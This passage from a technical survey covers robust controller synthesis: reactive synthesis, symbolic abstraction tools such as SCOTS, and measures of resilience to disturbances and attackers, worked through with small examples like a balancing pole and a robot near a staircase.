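All these problems come with a controller already built in, so the tools only have to do verification. Synthesis is less advanced. Anevlavis tested robust controlled invariant sets with disturbances on systems with up to 20 variables, while the beam problem has 2,000 variables under a freely varying load. The two computations ran on different problems, so these figures are not directly comparable.

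### A known model and a known bound

In each of these problems the organisers supply the equations and the limits on the disturbance. Every proof described so far needs both, and the pole example shows that an error in either can invalidate the guarantee. At d = 0.6 the controller can hold the whole safe set. If the true limit is 0.7, a full push from x = 2 leads to 2.4 − 1 + 0.7 = 2.1, and the guarantee fails at the first step. If the limit is right but the growth rate is 30 per cent per step instead of 20, the recursion settles at r = (1 − d)/0.3, and the largest set that the controller can hold shrinks from |x| ≤ 2 to |x| ≤ 1.33.

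A design can cover the mismatch by allowing a larger disturbance. Within the safe set, a factor of 1.3 instead of 1.2 adds at most 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 to the push, so a design for d = 0.8 covers both. But that design can hold only |x| ≤ 1, while an engineer with the right equation could hold |x| ≤ 1.33. The inequality for input-to-state stability can be stated without a limit on w, but it gives a numerical bound only once a limit is chosen. The gain of 2 also depends on the equation 0.5x + w. If the true factor is 1.3, the same rule gives 0.6x + w and a gain of 2.5.

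## Finite models and automatic controller synthesis, 1969 to the 2020s

The iteration for the largest safe set always stops when the game has finitely many states and inputs. Computer scientists came to these finite games from a question in logic about circuits, and solved them for much richer specifications than "stay inside this set". Control engineers then learned to build finite models that cover the behavior of continuous systems, so they could use the same algorithms.

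### From Church's problem to reactive synthesis

In 1957 the logician Alonzo Church asked whether an algorithm could turn a logical specification into a circuit. The circuit receives one input symbol at each step, forever, and must produce an output symbol before receiving the next input. The specification relates the infinite input sequence to the infinite output sequence. Church did not explicitly limit the question to circuits with finite memory, as *Synthesis of Infinite State Systems* (2025) points out, though most later work did.

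*The Church Synthesis Problem with Parameters* (2007) credits Robert McNaughton with observing that Church's synthesis problem is a game. One player picks the inputs and tries to violate the specification, while the other picks the outputs and tries to satisfy it. Büchi and Landweber solved the problem in 1969. Their algorithm decides whether a finite-state solution exists and constructs one if it does, as *A Curry-Howard Approach to Church's Synthesis* (2018) explains. One of the two players always has a winning strategy, and according to *History-Deterministic Parity Automata* (2025), this strategy needs only finite memory. For example, a robot that has to alternate between two rooms needs one bit to remember which room comes next.

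Büchi and Landweber wrote specifications in monadic second-order logic, for which the worst-case running time of synthesis exceeds every fixed tower of exponentials. In the late 1980s, Amir Pnueli and Roni Rosner took up the problem for linear temporal logic. Earlier attempts had only looked for some sequence of inputs and outputs that satisfied the formula, which assumes that the environment cooperates. For example, a specification might require a traffic light to be green now exactly when a car will arrive at the next step. Every sequence of arrivals has a matching sequence of lights, but no controller can produce it without knowing the next arrival in advance. Pnueli (2006), in *Synthesis of Designs*, says that such specifications require clairvoyance.

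Pnueli and Rosner showed in 1989 that synthesis from linear temporal logic takes doubly exponential time in the worst case. For a formula of length 10, a bound of the form 2^(2ⁿ) is about 10³⁰⁸. Pnueli attributes each exponent to one step of the method. The first step translates the formula into an automaton that may guess. For "eventually always green", the automaton guesses the moment after which the light stays green. In a game, a player cannot rely on guesses about the opponent's future moves, so the second step replaces the automaton with a deterministic one, which can be exponentially larger again. Bounded synthesis, which *Reactive Synthesis* contrasts with the game-based method, avoids the second step and searches for small controllers first.

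The doubly exponential result discouraged tool builders, according to *A multi-paradigm language for reactive synthesis* (2016), until researchers found fragments of temporal logic with cheaper algorithms. The best-known fragment is GR(1), short for generalized reactivity of rank 1, which Nir Piterman, Pnueli and Yaniv Sa'ar introduced in 2006. Apart from initial conditions and rules for single steps, a GR(1) specification has the form

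(always eventually a₁, …, always eventually aₘ) implies (always eventually g₁, …, always eventually gₙ)

where the a's are assumptions about the environment and the g's are the controller's goals. The time to solve such a game is polynomial in the number of its states. That number can still be exponential in the number of variables, since 30 yes-or-no variables have about a billion combinations.

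### Solving a game on a finite graph

One example is a vehicle on an icy ramp with positions 1 (at the top) to 4. Position 5 is off the ramp and unsafe. At each step the controller brakes or reverses uphill, and then the ice determines which of the outcomes in the table occurs.

| Position | After braking | After reversing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 or 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 or 3 | 1 or 2 |
| 3 | 3 or 4 | 2 or 4 |
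| 4 | 4 or 5 | 3 or 5 |

The algorithm starts with all the safe positions, {1, 2, 3, 4}, and repeatedly removes those where neither input guarantees that the vehicle stays in the set. It removes position 4 first, because either input may lead to 5, and then position 3, because either input may lead to 4. Position 2 remains because reversing keeps the vehicle in the set, and position 1 remains because both inputs do, so the set {1, 2} no longer changes. The controller can keep the vehicle safe from these two positions with the rule "reverse at 2". From 3, the vehicle may slide back up to 2, but with either input it may instead slide to 4 and then off the ramp.

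Every round either removes a state or ends the computation, so N states need at most N rounds. If the program counts how many of each input's successors have been removed, the total work is proportional to the number of transitions. For a reachability specification, the set grows instead. The algorithm starts with the target and adds each state from which some input leads into the set whatever the disturbance.

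Synthesizing a controller that patrols between two regions forever combines the two procedures. An inner loop finds all states from which the controller can force a visit to one region and then continue inside a candidate set Z. The outer loop removes from Z every state that fails this test for either region and runs the inner loop again. The assumptions in a GR(1) specification add a third loop.

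### Covering a continuous system with a finite one

A symbolic abstraction divides the state space into cells and treats each cell as one state of a finite game. For every cell and every input on a finite list, the computer over-approximates the set of possible next states, including the effect of the disturbance, and adds a transition to each cell that this set intersects. It then solves the game and stores the winning inputs in a table. At run time, the controller determines which cell contains the current state and applies the input stored for that cell.

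Take the pole x⁺ = 1.2x + u + w with pushes of up to d = 0.75 and the inputs −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. In a cell with centre c and half-width h, the input u leads to an interval with

centre 1.2c + u and half-width 1.2h + d.

For the cell from 1 to 1.2 and full force to the left, the interval runs from −0.55 to 1.19 and touches nine cells. If the controller knew x exactly and could adjust u to it, the half-width would be only d. The extra 1.2h is the price of using one input for a whole cell. Its effect on the safety game for |x| ≤ 2 depends on the grid:

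| Cells | Half-width h | 1.2h + d | Cells left after each round | Winning states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.25 | 1.05 | 8, 6, 4, 0 | none |
| 20 | 0.1 | 0.87 | 20, 18, 16, 14, 12 | −1.2 to 1.2 |
| exact solution | – | 0.75 | – | −1.25 to 1.25 |

On the coarse grid, the candidate set shrinks to |x| ≤ 1, and then every cell is removed because its successors extend 1.05 on each side. The algorithm reports failure although a controller exists. On the finer grid, it finds a controller for nearly the whole robust controlled invariant set. Failure is therefore inconclusive, as it is in verification with over-approximated sets.

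For a differential equation, the computer simulates the motion from the centre of the cell and bounds how far neighbouring trajectories can drift from it. For the continuous-time pole ẋ = 0.2x + u + w and a time step of 1, the bound in *Feedback Refinement Relations for the Synthesis of Symbolic Controllers* (Reissig, Weber and Rungger, 2015) gives a half-width of 1.22h + 1.11d. The push contributes slightly more than d because the instability amplifies it during the step.

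The number of cells grows with the dimension as fast as it does on the grids for Hamilton-Jacobi equations, and the computer must also handle the transitions between cells. With 100 cells per dimension, 20 inputs and successor sets three cells wide along each dimension, there are 540 million transitions in three dimensions and about 1.5 × 10¹⁶ in six.

### Which strategies carry over

For verification it is enough that the finite model covers every behaviour of the real system. For control it must also record who makes each choice, as Pola and Tabuada (2007), in *Symbolic Models for Nonlinear Control Systems*, show with the equation

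ẋ = −2x + 2uv

where the controller chooses u between 1 and 2 and the disturbance v lies between 0.4 and 1. (The paper prints the last term as uv, but its numbers need the factor 2.) Their finite model has three symbols, which stand for the states within 0.6 of 0, 1 and 2. The system starts at x = 0 and, after one unit of time, has to be in the range of the second or third symbol, at 0.4 or above. According to the finite model, u = 1 and u = 2 both work. In reality u = 1 leads to 0.865 when v = 1 but only to 0.346 when v = 0.4. With u = 2 the state reaches at least 0.692 whatever the disturbance.

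The two models are nevertheless equivalent in the usual sense, approximate bisimulation, which means that each step of one has a matching step in the other and the resulting states again match to within a precision ε. But each matching step has its own disturbance, so a controller that relies on the match is in effect choosing the disturbance v as well as the control input u. Plain simulation, which requires matching steps in only one direction, has the same defect.

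Pola and Tabuada's remedy, alternating approximate bisimulation, puts the choices in the order of the game:

for every input of the first system there is an input of the second such that, for every disturbance of the second, there is a disturbance of the first that leads to matching states

and the same with the systems exchanged. A winning strategy on the finite model then carries over to the real system with an error of at most ε, whatever the disturbance does. Because the relation runs in both directions, failure on the finite model is informative too, up to the precision ε.

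Pola and Tabuada proved that a symbolic model with this property exists for every ε > 0 if the system is incrementally stable and its inputs and disturbances take values in closed, bounded sets. Incremental stability means that any two trajectories under the same inputs and disturbances converge to each other. The model has countably many states, but only finitely many when restricted to a bounded region. *Approximately bisimilar symbolic models for nonlinear control systems* (2007) had proved the corresponding result for systems without disturbances.

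The theorem does not cover the pole. Two poles that start 0.01 apart and receive the same inputs and pushes are more than 1 apart after 26 steps, so a single symbol cannot represent both. Pola and Tabuada use the equation ẋ = x to show that, in general, unstable systems have no such model, even with countably many symbols. The 20-cell grid still produced a controller because its model only has to include all of the pole's behaviours, and may include others that the pole does not have. Those extra behaviours can prevent a controller from being found, so the failure of the 8-cell grid does not show that the pole cannot be controlled.

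Reissig and colleagues found a practical problem with alternating relations. The input to the real system may depend on its exact state, while a digital controller often receives only a symbol for the cell containing that state. In one of their examples, two states share a symbol. Input 0 takes the system from the first state to the goal but leaves it in place if it starts in the second, and input 1 does the reverse. An alternating relation allows this because each state has an input that works, but the symbol alone does not determine which input to use. They also found that the real controller may have to store and run the whole abstraction, which can have billions of transitions.

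Their feedback refinement relation rules out both problems. If a real state x belongs to a cell q, it requires that

- every input allowed in q is allowed in x, and
- for the same input, every cell that contains a successor of x is a successor of q.

The pole's successor interval needs the extra 1.2h because the relation requires the same input in the finite model and the real system. With such a relation, any controller for the finite game works on the real system once an encoder gives the controller the current cell. The guarantee holds for every specification on single trajectories, including all of linear temporal logic. Reissig and colleagues also proved the converse, that if every controller for the finite model carries over in this way, the relation must be a feedback refinement relation. Enlarging the cells accounts for sensor errors, and for the pole an error of up to e again adds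 1.2e to the half-width.

### Sizes and run times

Rungger and Zamani's *SCOTS* presents a tool of the same name that automates this procedure for nonlinear systems. The user supplies a differential equation, a bound on how fast neighbouring trajectories separate, and the grid sizes. The table compares two case studies by Reissig and colleagues with two from *Neural Abstraction-Based Controller Synthesis and Deployment* (Majumdar, Salamati and Soudjani, 2023), which used neural networks to save memory. For the last two, the first time listed is the time taken to compress the model.

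| System | State variables | Disturbance | Size of the finite model | Build or compress | Solve the game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle patrolling a maze | 3 | none | 37 million transitions | 2.25 s | 0.54 s |
| Landing of a DC-9 aircraft | 3 | thrust, angle of attack, sensors | 9.4 billion transitions | 674 s | 26 s |
| Car | 4 | none | 5 million state–input pairs | 446 min | 21 min |
| Car with turn rate as a state | 5 | none | 31 million state–input pairs | 3,025 min | 312 min |

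The aircraft is the most relevant case for robustness. The controller must land it gently from an altitude of 55 metres, even though its thrust may deviate by 5,000 newtons and its angle of attack by a quarter of a degree. The maze shows the importance of tight successor sets. When Reissig and colleagues replaced their bound with one that ignores which input the vehicle uses, the number of transitions rose by only 16 per cent, but the game no longer had a solution.

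Independent comparisons show that dimension limits SCOTS. In *Inductive Certificate Synthesis for Control Design* (2018), SCOTS did very well on problems with two variables but failed to solve five problems within the three-hour limit, four of them with four or more variables. It solved two problems that the competing method could not, because that method can find only polynomial certificates. A very fine grid can make SCOTS too slow even in two dimensions. *Formal controller synthesis for hybrid systems using genetic programming* (2020) cites an experiment on an inverted pendulum in which SCOTS, with cells of size 0.001, had no result after 12 hours. ROCS, a tool that divides cells only where necessary, needed 400 seconds and 26,340 cells. MPI-SWS's *Mascot Scalable Controller Synthesis*, an extension of SCOTS with several grid layers, was five times as fast as SCOTS on one benchmark, according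 to its developers. Delays between sensor, controller and motor add to the state, and *SENSE* (2018), a tool that handles these delays, took 21 hours to synthesize one controller.

Controller synthesis often runs out of memory before it runs out of time. Storing the transitions of the five-variable car model would take 364 gigabytes, and the computer had 100. Majumdar and colleagues trained a neural network to predict the box of successors for each cell and input. They compared its prediction with the true box for every pair and enlarged all predictions by the largest error. The corrected network covers every transition of the original model, so a controller synthesized from it is sound. The method uses two networks, one for successors and one for predecessors, which take up 488 kilobytes.

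Besides requiring 50 hours of training, this saving makes the controller's game harder, because larger boxes add transitions that the original model does not have. On the pole's 20-cell grid, widening each interval by 0.02 at both ends would move the top of one successor interval from 1.19 to 1.21 and disqualify the outermost winning cell. A second version of the method classifies instead of predicting numbers. It adds far fewer false transitions but uses 33 megabytes for the same car.

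The finished controller can also be compressed. For a finer model of the car, Majumdar and colleagues replaced the 47-gigabyte table of winning inputs with a 1.5-megabyte network and a list of the 0.45 per cent of states where the network picks a wrong input. They built all their finite models from sampled trajectories, so the models are correct only with a stated confidence, but the compression adds no further uncertainty.

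None of these methods removes the exponential growth in the number of cells. Salamati's *Formal Controller Synthesis for Dynamical Systems* (2024) avoids solving one large game for a group of vehicles by first planning all their paths as if there were no disturbances. It then uses abstraction to build a separate controller for each vehicle that keeps it close to its path under the worst disturbance. This works if the plan leaves enough room around each path, but it may miss solutions that a joint game would find.

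### When the assumptions about the environment fail

A proof about a controller is only as good as its assumptions, and with a GR(1) specification the controller can sometimes make an assumption false itself. Suppose a delivery robot has the specification "if pedestrians always eventually get across the street, the robot always eventually delivers a parcel". The robot can park on the crossing and stay there, so that no pedestrian gets across. The "if" part is then false, which makes the specification true even though the robot never delivers anything. The synthesis algorithm does not favor a controller that delivers parcels over this one.

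In 2010, Uri Klein and Pnueli proposed looking for specifications whose assumptions the controller cannot force the environment to violate. An engineer can check this property beforehand and rewrite a specification that lacks it. In 2019, Rupak Majumdar, Nir Piterman and Anne-Kathrin Schmuck instead changed the algorithm so that the controller must always leave the environment a way to fulfil its "always eventually" assumptions. Parking on the crossing forever is then no longer a winning strategy. The computation needs four nested loops instead of three, but its worst-case running time grows at the same rate as before.

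Both replies deal with a controller that causes the violation. If the environment breaks an assumption on its own, the implication holds whatever the controller does, so the specification must define what the controller should do then. This choice can greatly affect how well the controller meets its commitments. *Specification and Reactive Synthesis of Robust Controllers* (2019) gives the example of a pump that keeps a mine from flooding, where the expected value of meeting the commitments ranges from 0 to 0.997 depending on the robustness criterion, with the same method and default action.

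The controller cannot cause a violation of the assumed bound on the pole's pushes, because w does not depend on u. A monitor can detect a push that exceeds the bound by computing w = x⁺ − 1.2x − u after each step, but only after the push has moved the pole. Suppose the pole is at x = 1.2 under the 20-cell controller, which was designed for d = 0.75, and a push of 0.8 arrives. The pole moves to 1.24, in a cell for which the table has no entry because the synthesis did not require one. Full force would still keep the pole safe if all later pushes stayed within 0.75.

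## Disturbances that nobody modelled, 2009 to 2026

When a push of 0.8 moved the pole to x = 1.24, its controller had no input to apply, and even switching off the motor would have counted as correct. The controller could have been designed for larger pushes, but only up to the pole's limit of 5/6. From 2009 on, researchers kept the assumptions that make synthesis possible, but also asked for reasonable behaviour after an assumption fails.

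### Grading how badly a requirement is broken

Roderick Bloem, Karin Greimel, Thomas Henzinger and Barbara Jobstmann gave an early answer in *Synthesizing Robust Systems* (2009). They look for the controller with the smallest ratio of its own errors to the environment's. Suppose two clients are assumed never to send requests in the same step, and a server must answer every request immediately but can answer only one per step. If both clients send requests together, the server has to leave one unanswered. A server that answers the other and then continues as usual makes one error for each error by the clients. A server that never answers another request also meets the original specification, but its ratio grows without limit. Neider and colleagues mention a later version for GR(1) specifications, in which the controller must recover from a temporary violation with as few errors as possible.

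In 2011, Rupak Majumdar, Elaine Render and Paulo Tabuada defined a distance between the states of a finite model. They described a disturbance only by its size, which is how far it moves the system from the state the controller intended. Their strategies guarantee a weakened specification, which gets weaker as the disturbance grows. This is a discrete property similar to input-to-state stability, in which small disturbances have small effects.

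Tabuada and Daniel Neider changed the logic itself. Their robust linear temporal logic (2016) replaces true and false by five values. For a requirement "always p", where p is a simple condition on the state, the values are:

| Value | When p holds |
|---|---|
| 1111 | at every step |
| 0111 | at every step from some point on |
| 0011 | infinitely often |
| 0001 | at least once, but only finitely often |
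| 0000 | never |

An "and" takes the lower of two values and an "or" the higher. "If A then G" is fully true if G's value is at least as high as A's, and otherwise it has the value of G. This rule solves the problem of the broken assumption. Take the specification "if the floor is always dry, the robot always keeps a metre away from the walls". In ordinary temporal logic, a single puddle makes the specification true whatever the robot does. In the robust version, a floor that is wet for a while and dry ever after gives the assumption the value 0111, so for the specification to be fully true, the robot must eventually keep its distance for good. If wet and dry periods alternate forever, the assumption's value drops to 0011, and the robot must still be clear of the walls infinitely often.

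Synthesis from this logic takes doubly exponential time in the worst case, as it does for the ordinary logic. The five values record only the kind of failure, so a robot that comes too close to the wall for one step gets the same value, 0111, as one that stays there for a million steps.

### Counting disturbances

Eric Dallal, Neider and Tabuada introduced a count of disturbances for safety specifications in 2016. Their method adds disturbance edges to the graph of a finite game. When the controller moves, a disturbance may override its choice and send the system along one of these edges. The engineer has to list the possible effects of disturbances, such as a slip into the next cell, but not when or how often they occur. The opponent does not control the disturbances, because an opponent that could cause them at will would often make the specification impossible to meet. Neider and colleagues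 extended the method to a much wider class of specifications, including all of linear temporal logic.

A strategy is k-resilient from a state if it wins every play from there that contains fewer than k disturbances. A 1-resilient strategy therefore wins if there are no disturbances, and a 3-resilient strategy wins if there are at most two. The resilience of a state is the largest k for which such a strategy exists, and it is 0 if the controller cannot guarantee a win even without disturbances.

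A robot moves along a line of cells 1 to 4, with a staircase at cell 0 from which it cannot return. At each step it can stay or move to a neighbouring cell, but a disturbance moves it one cell towards the staircase instead. If the robot only has to avoid the staircase, cell i has resilience i. From cell 4, three disturbances in a row take the robot to cell 1, and a fourth takes it down the stairs. No controller can do better, because disturbances may occur consecutively, leaving the robot no chance to move away.

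Some states tolerate more than any fixed number of disturbances. In an example by Neider and colleagues, a father keeps asking his daughter Alice to fetch water in a clay jug. She can go herself or send one of her two brothers.

- If she sends the younger brother, he may drop the jug, and one such accident is a disaster. This choice has resilience 1.
- If she sends the older brother, the father may get angry that she did not go herself. She loses only if this happens infinitely often. Her resilience is then ω, which means that she can tolerate any finite number of disturbances but not infinitely many.
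- If she goes herself, no disturbance can occur. Her resilience is ω + 1, the value for states from which the controller wins even under infinitely many disturbances.

In a graph with N states, every finite resilience is below N. The algorithm finds the finite values by giving ranks to states:

1. Solve the ordinary game without disturbances, and give rank 0 to every state from which the controller loses.
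2. If a disturbance edge leads from a state to one of rank r, the state gets rank r + 1, unless it already has a lower rank.
3. For each rank k found so far, solve an ordinary game in which the opponent also wins by reaching a state of rank k or lower. The states from which he wins get rank k, again unless they have a lower one.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes.

On the line of cells, step 1 gives rank 0 to the staircase. Step 2 gives rank 1 to cell 1, then rank 2 to cell 2 in the next round, and so on up to cell 4. Step 3 changes nothing, because the robot can always stay where it is.

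Step 3 matters when the robot has a task, such as returning infinitely often to a charging point in cell 1. Cell 1 still gets rank 1, since one disturbance there is fatal. In step 3, the robot must visit cell 1 but loses the game as soon as it does, so cells 2, 3 and 4 also get rank 1. However far from the stairs it starts, the robot must eventually visit a cell where a single disturbance can end the run.

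The states without a rank have resilience ω or ω + 1. The algorithm tells them apart by solving one more game, which Neider and colleagues call "rigged". In this game, whenever it is the controller's turn to move, the opponent may take a disturbance edge instead. The states from which the controller still wins have resilience ω + 1. The final strategy follows a plan that never voluntarily enters a state of lower resilience, and after each disturbance it switches to the plan for the new state. It can detect disturbances without a sensor by comparing the state reached with the one its move should have led to.

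All this requires solving a number of ordinary games proportional to the number of states, so it adds only a polynomial factor to the running time. Every temporal logic specification can be translated into a parity game, a standard form for which the whole computation takes quasipolynomial time. That is the best known bound even without disturbances. The resulting strategy needs no memory beyond what the translation adds.

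The method's one formal requirement is that changing a finite beginning of a play never changes who wins. "Never enter cell 0" does not meet this requirement, which is why the staircase has to be a trap. Neider and colleagues show how the method fails without it, using a game in which the controller loses after more than k visits to a certain state. Only disturbances cause further visits, so the resilience is finite. But the controller wins everywhere without disturbances, so the ranking never starts. Adding a counter to the state fixes this.

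Resilience also doesn't measure how often a strategy exposes the system to risk. A robot that charges every minute and one that charges once a day both have resilience 1, although the second spends far less time beside the stairs. Neider and colleagues discuss a game of this kind, where more memory always allows the controller to visit the dangerous state more rarely, so no strategy visits it least often.

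### Disturbance spikes in continuous systems

To use this algorithm on a continuous system, someone has to specify the disturbance edges. Samuel, Mallik and colleagues (2020) compute them automatically in *Resilient Abstraction-Based Controller Design*. Their example is a robot that serves coffee in an office where the floor is sometimes wet. If the disturbance bound assumed wet floors everywhere and at all times, no controller would exist, but a bound for dry floors would leave the robot unprepared for water.

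The user supplies two disturbance sets, a small one for normal operation and a larger one for occasional spikes. The program builds a symbolic abstraction for each set on the same grid. Transitions that appear only in the second abstraction become disturbance edges. These edges depend on the chosen input, unlike those in the original games, because driving a robot away from a wall is less risky than driving it along the wall. A cell therefore gets a rank from a disturbance only if every remaining safe input carries such a risk. After each round, the algorithm deletes the inputs that may lead into a cell of known rank.

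As an example, suppose the discrete-time pole has no normal disturbance and a spike is a push of up to 1.5. Under full force, a spike takes the pole from a lean of |x| to at most 1.2|x| − 1 + 1.5. This exceeds 2 if |x| is above 1.25, so those states have resilience 1. States with a lean of 1.25 or less have resilience 2, because one spike cannot take the pole past 2 but can leave it at 1.5 or beyond, where a second spike could. On the grid of 20 cells from the previous section, the edge of this region moves in from 1.25 to 1.2. In general, Samuel and colleagues prove only that the final controller tolerates at least as many spikes as the finite model predicts, and another controller may tolerate more.

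Their tool, RESCOT, extends SCOTS. In one test, a wheeled robot can reach its target through a narrow passage or a wide one, and normal disturbances change its velocity by up to 0.05. SCOTS alone takes 24 minutes, and its controller steers the robot through the narrow passage, which is shorter and equally safe under normal disturbances. RESCOT's controller uses the wide passage. With spikes of up to 2, RESCOT takes 49 minutes and finds three levels of resilience. With spikes of up to 0.5, it finds 16 levels, because it takes more small spikes to push the robot into an obstacle. This computation takes 7.4 hours, because each further level requires another round of games. A larger problem with two targets and several obstacles takes 17 hours.

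Samuel and colleagues give two reasons against assigning a low probability to each spike, though doing so might lead to similar routes. The probabilities are often hard to obtain, and an engineer cannot tell from a success probability of 99 per cent whether the robot is certain to succeed if no spike occurs.

### The largest tolerable disturbance

Counting suits events that are either present or absent. For wind or friction, which act all the time, the more natural question is how large they may become. An older measure, the robustness of signal temporal logic, seems to answer it but measures something else. It assigns a number to a single trajectory by a few rules:

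- A condition such as |x| ≤ 2 has the value 2 − |x|, the distance to its limit.
- "Not" changes the sign, and "and" takes the minimum.
- "Always" takes the minimum over its time window, and "eventually" the maximum.

A positive value means the trajectory satisfies the formula, and its size indicates the margin. The controlled pole from the first example passed through 1, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1. On this trajectory, "always |x| ≤ 2" has the value 1, "eventually |x| ≤ 0.2" has 0.1, and both together have 0.1.

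Saoud, Jagtap and Soudjani (2024), in *Temporal Logic Resilience for Dynamical Systems*, point out that robustness moves the finished trajectory up or down and ignores how the system reacts to disturbances. They define the resilience of a starting state as the largest ε such that every trajectory from it satisfies the specification when each component of the disturbance is at most ε at every step. Let the pole start upright and require |x| ≤ 0.5 for three steps. Without a disturbance it stays at zero under any of the three rules below, so its robustness is 0.5 in each case. With pushes it makes a great difference whether the system amplifies them:

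| Rule | Next state | Largest lean after three pushes of ε | Robustness | Resilience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no control | 1.2x + w | 3.64ε | 0.5 | 0.14 |
| u = −0.7x | 0.5x + w | 1.75ε | 0.5 | 0.29 |
| u = −1.2x | w | ε | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The same division works for any linear system x⁺ = Ax + w and any requirement g·x ≤ h at step N:

resilience = (h − g·Aᴺx) / (|g| + |gA| + … + |gAᴺ⁻¹|)

Here g is a row of numbers and |·| adds up the absolute values of its entries. The numerator is the margin of the undisturbed trajectory, which must not be negative, and the denominator is the most that disturbances of size 1 can reduce it. If there are several inequalities or steps to check, the resilience is the smallest of the resulting values. In a two-variable example by Saoud and colleagues, the trajectory from (−4, 6) has a margin of 0.316 at the third step, the denominator is 2.71, and the resilience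 is 0.1166. They compute resilience by linear programming, which also handles disturbance sets of other shapes.

Requirements with an "or" are harder. The resilience of "A or B" is at least the larger of the two separate values but may exceed both. In one example, the next state lies on the common edge of two target boxes. An arbitrarily small disturbance can push it out of either box, so the resilience is zero for each box alone but 0.5 for their union. A deadline is an "or" over time steps, so checking each step separately gives only a lower bound on the resilience.

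To get closer to the true resilience for specifications with deadlines, Saoud and colleagues sample disturbance sequences at random and solve the problem for the samples. They apply this to a DC motor whose current and speed must enter a target box within three steps, and report a resilience of 0.0485 with 99 per cent confidence. This figure is doubtful because some of the 1,000 trajectories they simulated with disturbances of this size missed the target, and by definition a single miss means that the resilience is lower. With the parameters as printed, the resilience would be zero, because even without disturbances the current falls only from 0.4 to about 0.376 in three steps, and the upper limit of the box is 0.35.

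Two methods for nonlinear systems give different resilience values for a car that follows another at a distance of about 60 metres. Replacing the equations with linear bounds gives 0.0042. A solver that works directly on the nonlinear equations, testing one value of ε after another, gives 0.0121, about three times as much. A resilience of 0.0121 corresponds to an error of about 0.012 metres per second in the speed of the car ahead and 16.6 newtons in the driving force.

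### Controllers that maximize resilience

In the table above, the rule u = −1.2x is best. In *Maximally Resilient Controllers under Temporal Logic Specifications*, Ait Si, Das and colleagues (2025) automate the search for such a rule. They fix the form of the controller, for example u = α₁x + α₂, and let an optimizer choose the parameters together with ε. When the system and controller are linear and the target region at each step is convex, they convert the requirement "for every disturbance" exactly into finitely many polynomial constraints. The optimizer may still stop at a suboptimal solution, but every solution it finds is a valid controller for its own ε.

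The exact version ignores limits on the input, which can change the answer considerably. If the pole has to stay within |x| ≤ 2 for three steps from an upright start, the optimum is again u = −1.2x, with a resilience of 2. But at x = 2 that rule requires a force of 2.4, and the motor can supply only 1. Even if the motor uses its full force, a disturbance of size d that always pushes in the direction of the lean moves the pole to at least d after one step, 2.2d − 1 after two and 3.64d − 2.2 after three. The last value is within the limit of 2 only if d is at most 1.15, so no controller with this motor can withstand a larger disturbance.

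Ait Si and colleagues also use sampling, which lets them include input limits, nonlinear equations and general specifications. They draw disturbance sequences of unit size, scale them all by ε, and look for the largest ε and the parameters that work for every sample. The guarantee is probabilistic and applies to the distribution they sampled from. The samples are very unlikely to include worst-case sequences. For the uncontrolled pole, the worst sequence consists of full pushes in one direction. If each push is drawn uniformly between −ε and ε, a sequence of three pushes comes within 10 per cent of that worst case in one draw out of 4,000, and a sequence of ten in one out of about five trillion.

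In continuous time the disturbance can vary at every instant, so its effects can't be summed over a finite number of steps. *Temporal Logic Resilience for Continuous-Time Systems* (Das, Monir and colleagues, 2026) first computes an envelope around the undisturbed trajectory that contains every trajectory with disturbances up to ε. The envelope's width is proportional to ε. The paper then uses signal temporal logic robustness to look for the largest ε at which the specification still holds. Because the envelope may be wider than necessary, the result is a lower bound on the resilience.

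How useful this bound is depends on the envelope. Das and colleagues split the motion of a linear system into components that grow or decay at their own rates (its Jordan form) and bound each at its own rate. A cruder method replaces each entry of the system matrix by its absolute value, and so may treat a force that pulls the system back as one that drives it away. For the continuous-time pole under the gentle rule, ẋ = −0.5x + w, the widths after time t are

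2(1 − e^(−0.5t))·ε with the actual rate, and 2(e^(0.5t) − 1)·ε with its absolute value.

At t = 4 these are 1.73ε and 12.8ε. If the pole starts upright and must stay within |x| ≤ 1 until then, the first envelope proves a resilience of 0.58, which is exact for a single variable, and the second proves only 0.078. As the pole has to stay safe for longer, the first value never falls below 0.5, while the second goes to zero.

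### Bursts and attackers

The two measures can give very different results for the same system. The discrete-time pole withstands pushes of up to 5/6 at every step forever, and a jolt of 1.5 is far too large by this measure. By the count, the pole tolerates one such jolt from any lean up to 1.25. Both guarantees are correct, but neither describes how disturbances are spread over time.

This omission makes the count cautious. If the robot in cell 2 always gets at least one undisturbed step after each disturbance, it can slip to cell 1, move back up and repeat this forever, although cell 2 has a resilience of 2. Majumdar, Render and Tabuada had covered this case in 2011 with controllers that tolerate infinitely many transient errors, as long as the errors are rare enough.

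Spacing is a strong assumption, however, because the causes of disturbances often persist. Suppose a disturbance occurs in 1 per cent of steps. It takes four disturbances in a row to push the robot from cell 4 straight down the stairs. If disturbances are independent, the chance that this happens in the next four steps is 0.01⁴, or one in a hundred million. If each disturbance is followed by another with probability 0.9, because the robot is standing on a wet patch, the chance is 0.01 × 0.9³, or about one in 137. Cell 4 has resilience 4 in both cases, so an engineer who treats that number as a level of safety is assuming that disturbances are roughly independent.

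Neider and colleagues describe disturbances as rare events that nobody directs against the controller. But a k-resilient strategy wins every play with fewer than k disturbances, even if an attacker chooses their timing. In *Optimally Resilient Strategies in Pushdown Safety Games*, Neider, Totzke and Zimmermann (2019) let the opponent choose when disturbances occur and change the winning condition to limit how many he may use. For safety specifications, solving this ordinary game shows whether a state has at least a given finite resilience. They apply this method to recursive programs, where a disturbance can be an exception. Because the call stack can grow without limit, resilience has no upper bound fixed in advance.

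The value ω, however, guarantees success only if the disturbances eventually stop, and an attacker has no reason to stop. Against an opponent with unlimited disturbances, only ω + 1 helps, because it guarantees success even if the disturbances never stop. The robot that charges once a day is less likely to have an accident beside the stairs, but it loses this advantage against an attacker, who can wait until it gets there.

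Models that treat faults as hostile from the start can be much harder to solve. Neider and colleagues cite work by Thomas Brihaye and others on games with a saboteur, where deciding whether the controller can keep the cost of sabotage below a given threshold takes exponential time in the worst case. These games also differ in other ways from the problem Neider and colleagues study, so hostility may not account for all of the extra difficulty.

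Like the finite count, an exactly computed size ε is a worst-case bound, so it holds even against an attacker. The values that Saoud and colleagues and Ait Si and colleagues obtained by sampling do not give this guarantee, because an attacker would look for the sequences that random draws almost never contain.

In either case, the result holds only if the attacker stays within the model. A disturbance edge represents an effect the engineer thought of, but an attacker may find another, such as moving the robot two cells at once. The limits k and ε need the same kind of justification as the bound d, and so does any limit on the share of wrong judgements among human raters.

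## Guarantees computed from noisy measurements instead of a model, 2017 to 2026

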